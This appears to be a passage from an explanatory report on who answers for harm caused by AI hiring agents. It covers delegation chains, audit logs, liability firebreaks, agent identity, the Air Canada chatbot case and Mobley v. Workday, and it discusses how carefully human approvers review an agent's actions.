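Deleting the record early would protect privacy but could make a complaint impossible to investigate. Once the postponed rules apply, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Investigators may still be unable to replay the agent's steps, because a log may record that the agent opened an email without preserving the email's text.

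As a compromise, the firm could keep the full record in restricted storage until the deadline for legal claims has passed. It could also run a standard set of replays soon after each search, while the model is still available, and keep only the counts. Those counts would help with foreseeable complaints, such as those about pregnancy or a foreign name, but not with a candidate's later suspicion that the agent marked her down because a former boss had confused her with someone else.

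## Who answers for a delegated action

Even a perfect explanation of a rejection doesn't settle who has to correct it. Suppose a replay shows that a candidate for the warehouse job was mistaken for another woman with the same name. The logistics firm's recruiting agent had passed the reference checks to a sub-agent, a second agent that works for the first. The sub-agent found an online service that rates workers' reliability, and the service returned the other woman's low rating. The recruiting agent rejected the candidate because of that rating.

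Five organisations contributed to this. The rating service matched people by name alone. The company behind the sub-agent let it use unvetted services. The vendor of the recruiting agent didn't require a second source for a bad rating. The developer of the language model had trained it to trust tool results too readily. The firm let rejections go out without reading them. Each could say that its part was small and that it hadn't foreseen the result.

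### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty among public officials as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify the people responsible, and hard to find anyone responsible for all of it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim about learning machines. He argued that people are normally responsible only for what they can control and foresee, so if nobody can control or foresee what a learning machine does, nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes. He called this a responsibility gap.

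*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives reasons to think that agents make the problem worse. No single party controls every link between cause and harm, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law mostly assumes a sequence of human decisions. The mix-up fits this description because nobody at the firm or the vendor knew the rating service existed.

But Medsker and Virmani also think that calling a system "autonomous" obscures human choices. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can run without instructions at each step. For philosophers who follow Kant, autonomy is the capacity to give oneself moral law, which no current AI system has. A company that blames a failure on its agent's autonomy hasn't explained the failure, because it has stopped looking for the people who set the agent's permissions. In the mix-up, people decided that the sub-agent could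 use unknown services and that no person would read the rejections.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) deny that agency is a property inside a model. They argue that people attribute agency to one another in social interactions, and that this attribution is inseparable from who has to account for what. They warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this moves blame from the company to an opaque neural network. The incentive is plausible, but it doesn't make the description false. A system that finds its own tools does differ from a model that calculates credit scores.

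People can choose every permission an agent has without anyone choosing the outcome, so Medsker and Virmani's two claims can both be true. Whether this leaves a gap in accountability depends on what the candidate is asking for. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody for her to blame. But nobody has to be at fault for her to get an explanation, a corrected record or compensation. Many countries already make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault.

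*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a moral version of this idea, called strict moral answerability. On this view, whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions beforehand. If this is right, agents could, in rare cases, cause harm for which no one is to blame, but a gap in answerability would arise only if institutions failed to decide who must answer. Several of the five organisations are to blame for the mix-up, because they skipped obvious precautions.

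### What developers document before deployment

A model card describes a model, but an agent also has a scaffold, tools, memory and instructions that can change how it behaves. For example, Karvonen and Marks found that adding an employer's details to the prompt widened the racial gap in interview rates. A fairness result for the model alone may therefore not hold for the agent.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety, evaluation and social impact.

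| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. OpenAI did test ChatGPT Agent for fairness.

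Enterprise agents, which an employer is most likely to adapt for recruitment, had the least documentation, perhaps partly because their makers don't know what customers will build. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze platform as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

A blank field means only that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so a developer may have run tests and kept the results private. They also left out agents built for a single domain, such as recruiting. Some developers have probably published more since the end of 2025.

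### A checklist for the parts that change

*FAIR-A4* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, sets out what the older documents leave out. It writes an agent's action at time t as

a_t = π(m_t, o_t, T, P)

where π is the agent's way of choosing actions, m_t is its memory, o_t is what it has just observed, T is the set of tools it can use and P is the policy that governs it. Each action then changes the memory:

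m_{t+1} = u(m_t, o_t, a_t)

Existing documents cover P, sometimes π, and the training data. They reveal little about what the agent's memory contains, how that memory changes, or how the agent uses its tools. In the mix-up, the error came from a tool's result, so even an accurate model card could have given no warning of it.

The proposal starts from four principles for scientific data, which should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It applies these to an agent's memory, tools and decisions, and adds four more:

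| Property | What it requires | In the mix-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditable | A record of the memory, tool results and reasoning behind each action | The low rating and the step that used it |
| Accountable | A responsible party for each component | A named company that answers for outside ratings |
| Actionable | Ways to intervene during a run | A block on services that nobody has approved |
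| Attributable | A path from each output back to its sources | A link from the rejection to the other woman's record |

The checklist would have helped here, especially the block on unapproved services. But it requires only that somebody be responsible for each component and doesn't specify who, so a vendor that drew up the list could name the logistics firm in every row. Under the proposal, operators would also log the random seed and the probabilities behind each choice so that an auditor can replay it. A firm that rents its model from another company may be unable to get these. The paper illustrates its checklist with an imagined agent that defends a power network against cyberattacks, so it provides no evidence of how well the checklist works in practice.

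No document written in advance could have listed the rating service, because the sub-agent found it during the run. The vendor could have documented whether sub-agents may use new services, but only records from the run can show which ones they used.

### Tracing authority through the chain

The firm authorised the recruiting agent, which authorised the sub-agent, which called the rating service. This is a delegation chain, in which authority passes from a principal to an agent and then to other agents and tools. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes two measures of how much of such a chain an auditor can recover. For each relevant action, the auditor starts with whatever carried it out and works back towards the person or organisation that began the task, stopping at the first party missing from the records.

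Attribution completeness is the share of actions that the auditor can trace through the full chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the auditor identifies per action.

Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions, each involving a chain of four parties: a tool, a sub-agent, the main agent and the firm. An auditor can trace seven of the actions back to the firm. For the other three, the records show the tool and the sub-agent but not who gave the sub-agent its task.

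Completeness = 7/10 = 0.7

Depth = (7 × 4 + 3 × 2)/10 = 3.4

If the three incomplete records showed only the tool, completeness would still be 0.7, but depth would fall to 3.1. Depth therefore adds information about how early the trail stops.

Both measures treat all actions alike. Completeness could be a fairly high 0.7 when seven routine searches are traceable and three rejections are not. The auditor also needs to know the true chain to calculate either measure. This is easy in a test, where the tester has set up the chain, but in a dispute people often disagree about what the true chain is.

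The records also have to contain the right details. Suppose the firm's rule is that a bad rating counts only if a second source confirms it. If the log has no field for the second source, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains.

Keeping better records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, according to Nian and colleagues, some of whom built it. Its records show what made the call and in which session, but only part of the chain behind it. The researchers consider recovering the full chain during a run an open problem.

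### Points where liability stops

A complete record would show who delegated what to whom, but not who should bear the loss. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that each party answer to whoever gave it the task. Nobody could then escape a claim by blaming a subcontractor. After the mix-up, the firm would claim against the vendor, the vendor against the sub-agent's supplier, and the supplier against the rating service.

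Long chains make this slow and uncertain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". These are points, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. With a firebreak in place when the sub-agent found the rating service, either somebody would have had to guarantee the results or a manager at the firm would have received a request to approve the service.

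This would give the firm one party to claim against. But software has no money, so a company must cover any liability an agent accepts, and a small supplier may be unable to pay. The firebreak also protects the firm more than the candidate. She has no contract with anyone in the chain, so she still needs a law that lets her claim against one of them.

Asking a person for new authority has a different weakness. The manager probably knows nothing about the rating service and wants the search to continue. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not really control. If the manager clicks "approve", the records will show a human decision, even though the manager had no means of checking the service.

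### What an agent's credentials can't prove

All these schemes depend on knowing which agent did what. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the standards that could establish this. OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password, works well for a single handover but has no way to link several. The rating service therefore couldn't use it to verify that the sub-agent's authority came from the firm through the recruiting agent, or that the permissions had narrowed at each step.

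Another standard, SPIFFE, can prove which running program sent a request, but even a genuine credential is limited evidence of how an agent will behave.

Many organisations don't use the tools that already exist. According to industry figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key to the firm's calendar, its log can't show which of them cancelled an interview. Outsiders also have trouble identifying agents. Of the 30 agents in the index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that websites could verify their source, and six used identifiers that resembled those of an ordinary Chrome browser.

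Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect that as agents from different organisations interact, there will be more failures that no single organisation can control. The logistics firm can require record-keeping in its contract with the vendor, but it has no contract with the developer of an agent that negotiates for a candidate.

### A chatbot's promise and a vendor's rejections

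In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal held the airline responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. A passenger had asked about reduced fares after a death in the family, and the chatbot replied that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal took it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

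This is the kind of deflection that Timaite and Castelle warn about, and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia easily rejected it. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned wrong information on a company's own website, so there was an obvious party to hold responsible.

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the harder question of who answers when an employer uses another company's software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that US employment discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" has its older legal meaning here and refers to Workday the company, not its software.

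In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because its software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the claims that Workday was an employment agency. The remaining claim was disparate impact, meaning that the software put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

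An obvious defence is that a legal agent acts under its principal's control, whereas employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang replies that a principal can have a right of control without using it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch off features and overrule individual results. What matters, in Chang's view, is how much of the decision the employer has handed over:

| What the vendor supplies | Is the vendor the employer's agent? |
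| --- | --- |
| A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out people over 40 | No |
| Recommendations that recruiters treat as one input among several | No |
| Recommendations that recruiters almost never overrule | Yes |
| Software that rejects applicants before anyone sees them | Yes |

The vendor of the warehouse agent belongs in the bottom row because its product sent 32 rejections that nobody read. A company that only publishes a model's weights would not be an employer's agent, since no employer has delegated anything to it.

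Chang points out that California adopted a similar definition in October 2025, and treats the agreement between the judge, the state's regulator and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence for the theory. The regulator's agreement is some evidence, but lawyers can be expected to agree with a ruling that favours their client.

### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The court has since approved a notice to potential members and ordered Workday to produce its customer list, according to Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*.

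Sellers (2026) reported in June, in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that the judge had refused to dismiss the claims. Workday challenged the latest version of the complaint, arguing that Mobley's side hadn't sufficiently connected its claims to California and had added allegations without permission. The court rejected most of this challenge, according to the law firm Duane Morris. In September, Chang expected that the case could be decided without a full trial within the next few years.

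The rulings so far allow Mobley to try to prove his case, but they don't establish that the software discriminated or that Workday was in fact an agent. Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this view, while the California district court hearing the case rejected it in 2017. If Workday wins on this point, the nationwide age claim would probably fail, but the agency theory could survive in the race and disability claims.

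If the theory succeeds in the United States, people like the warehouse candidate would have a second company to sue, which would help if the employer couldn't pay. The EU, by contrast, has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made this kind of claim easier for victims to prove, as Medsker and Virmani note.

### Contracts that pass the cost on

Even if someone sues the vendor, the vendor and the employer can shift the cost between them by contract. Chang considers this a strength of the system. The law holds the party that made the decision liable, and the two companies then negotiate who covers the loss.

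*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it, and calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

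Suppose a court orders the logistics firm to pay the candidate €40,000, and the standard contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of €6,000. The firm bears at least €34,000, although it could not change how the agent used ratings. A large employer might negotiate a higher limit. A firm that hires one manager a year probably has to accept the standard terms, so the committee's description seems to fit it better than Chang's.

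But the firm chose to let the agent send rejections unread. If it faced no liability, it would have little reason to supervise the agent. A reasonable division would make the vendor liable for how the product behaves as supplied, which the vendor can test, and the firm liable for the settings it changes and the checks it leaves out. A court would again need the records to establish who chose each setting.

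### What a manager's approval adds

The simplest way to make someone answerable for an agent's action is to have that person approve it, but products differ in when they require approval. In the index, three coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default, but agents that started automatically could run in the background without it.

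Approval is useful only if people look carefully, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Baum and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that human oversight is hard to do well even when a system presents clear decision points, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. This research is only indirect evidence about agents, but agents seem likely to be harder to oversee. Checking every action defeats the purpose of buying an agent that works independently, but a firm that checks only overall patterns may discover harm too late.

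The evidence in the Workday case is cruder. Mobley's lawyers point to rejections that arrived faster than a person could plausibly have read the application. Chang adds that claimants could cite a vendor's advertisements about how much screening time its product saves. Such evidence is easier to obtain than a record of what recruiters read, but it doesn't prove that they were careless.

The logistics firm would face the same pressure. Reviewing the 32 proposed rejections would take the manager five hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes each, or 16 minutes at 30 seconds each. Even a careful review would cover only 32 of the 334 people who didn't get an interview, because the agent never wrote to 280 of them and another 22 didn't reply.

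The firm could instead ask the manager to review only suspicious actions. In tests, Aegis stopped all 48 planned attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. If an agent made 1,000 calls, two of them harmful, and a filter with this error rate caught both, the manager would see about 14 warnings, of which about 12 would be false alarms. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. They recommend asking reviewers for more effort, such as a written justification, only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

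An employer can measure how carefully its managers review an agent's proposals by having the vendor add invented candidates whose rejection is clearly wrong. The approval rate alone is a poor measure, because a manager who approves 98% of proposals may be careless, or the agent may usually be right. If a manager overturns 6 of 20 planted rejections in a year, the estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. Even at 54%, the manager would miss nearly half of such errors.

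These numbers could also matter in court. Under Chang's test, a vendor is more likely to be the employer's agent if recruiters approve nearly everything. Vendors therefore have a reason to include an approval button even if nobody uses it carefully, and a measured catch rate would help a court judge how careful the review is. Approval doesn't necessarily protect the employer either. Chang cites a 2011 US Supreme Court decision under which a biased recommendation can still be the legal cause of a decision that someone else made.

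Baum and colleagues would have people do much of their work before the agent runs. The principal writes down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspects the results and revises the rules. For example, the logistics firm could tell its agent to ignore outside ratings until the candidate has had a chance to correct them, and to ask before rejecting anyone who meets all the stated requirements. These rules apply to every candidate and take up little more of the manager's time, but they cover only problems that somebody foresaw. The agent might also fail to follow them, so the firm would still need to inspect some cases.

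A final approval by the manager would have helped the candidate in the mix-up only if the screen had shown the other woman's work history next to the rating and the manager had noticed that it belonged to someone else.
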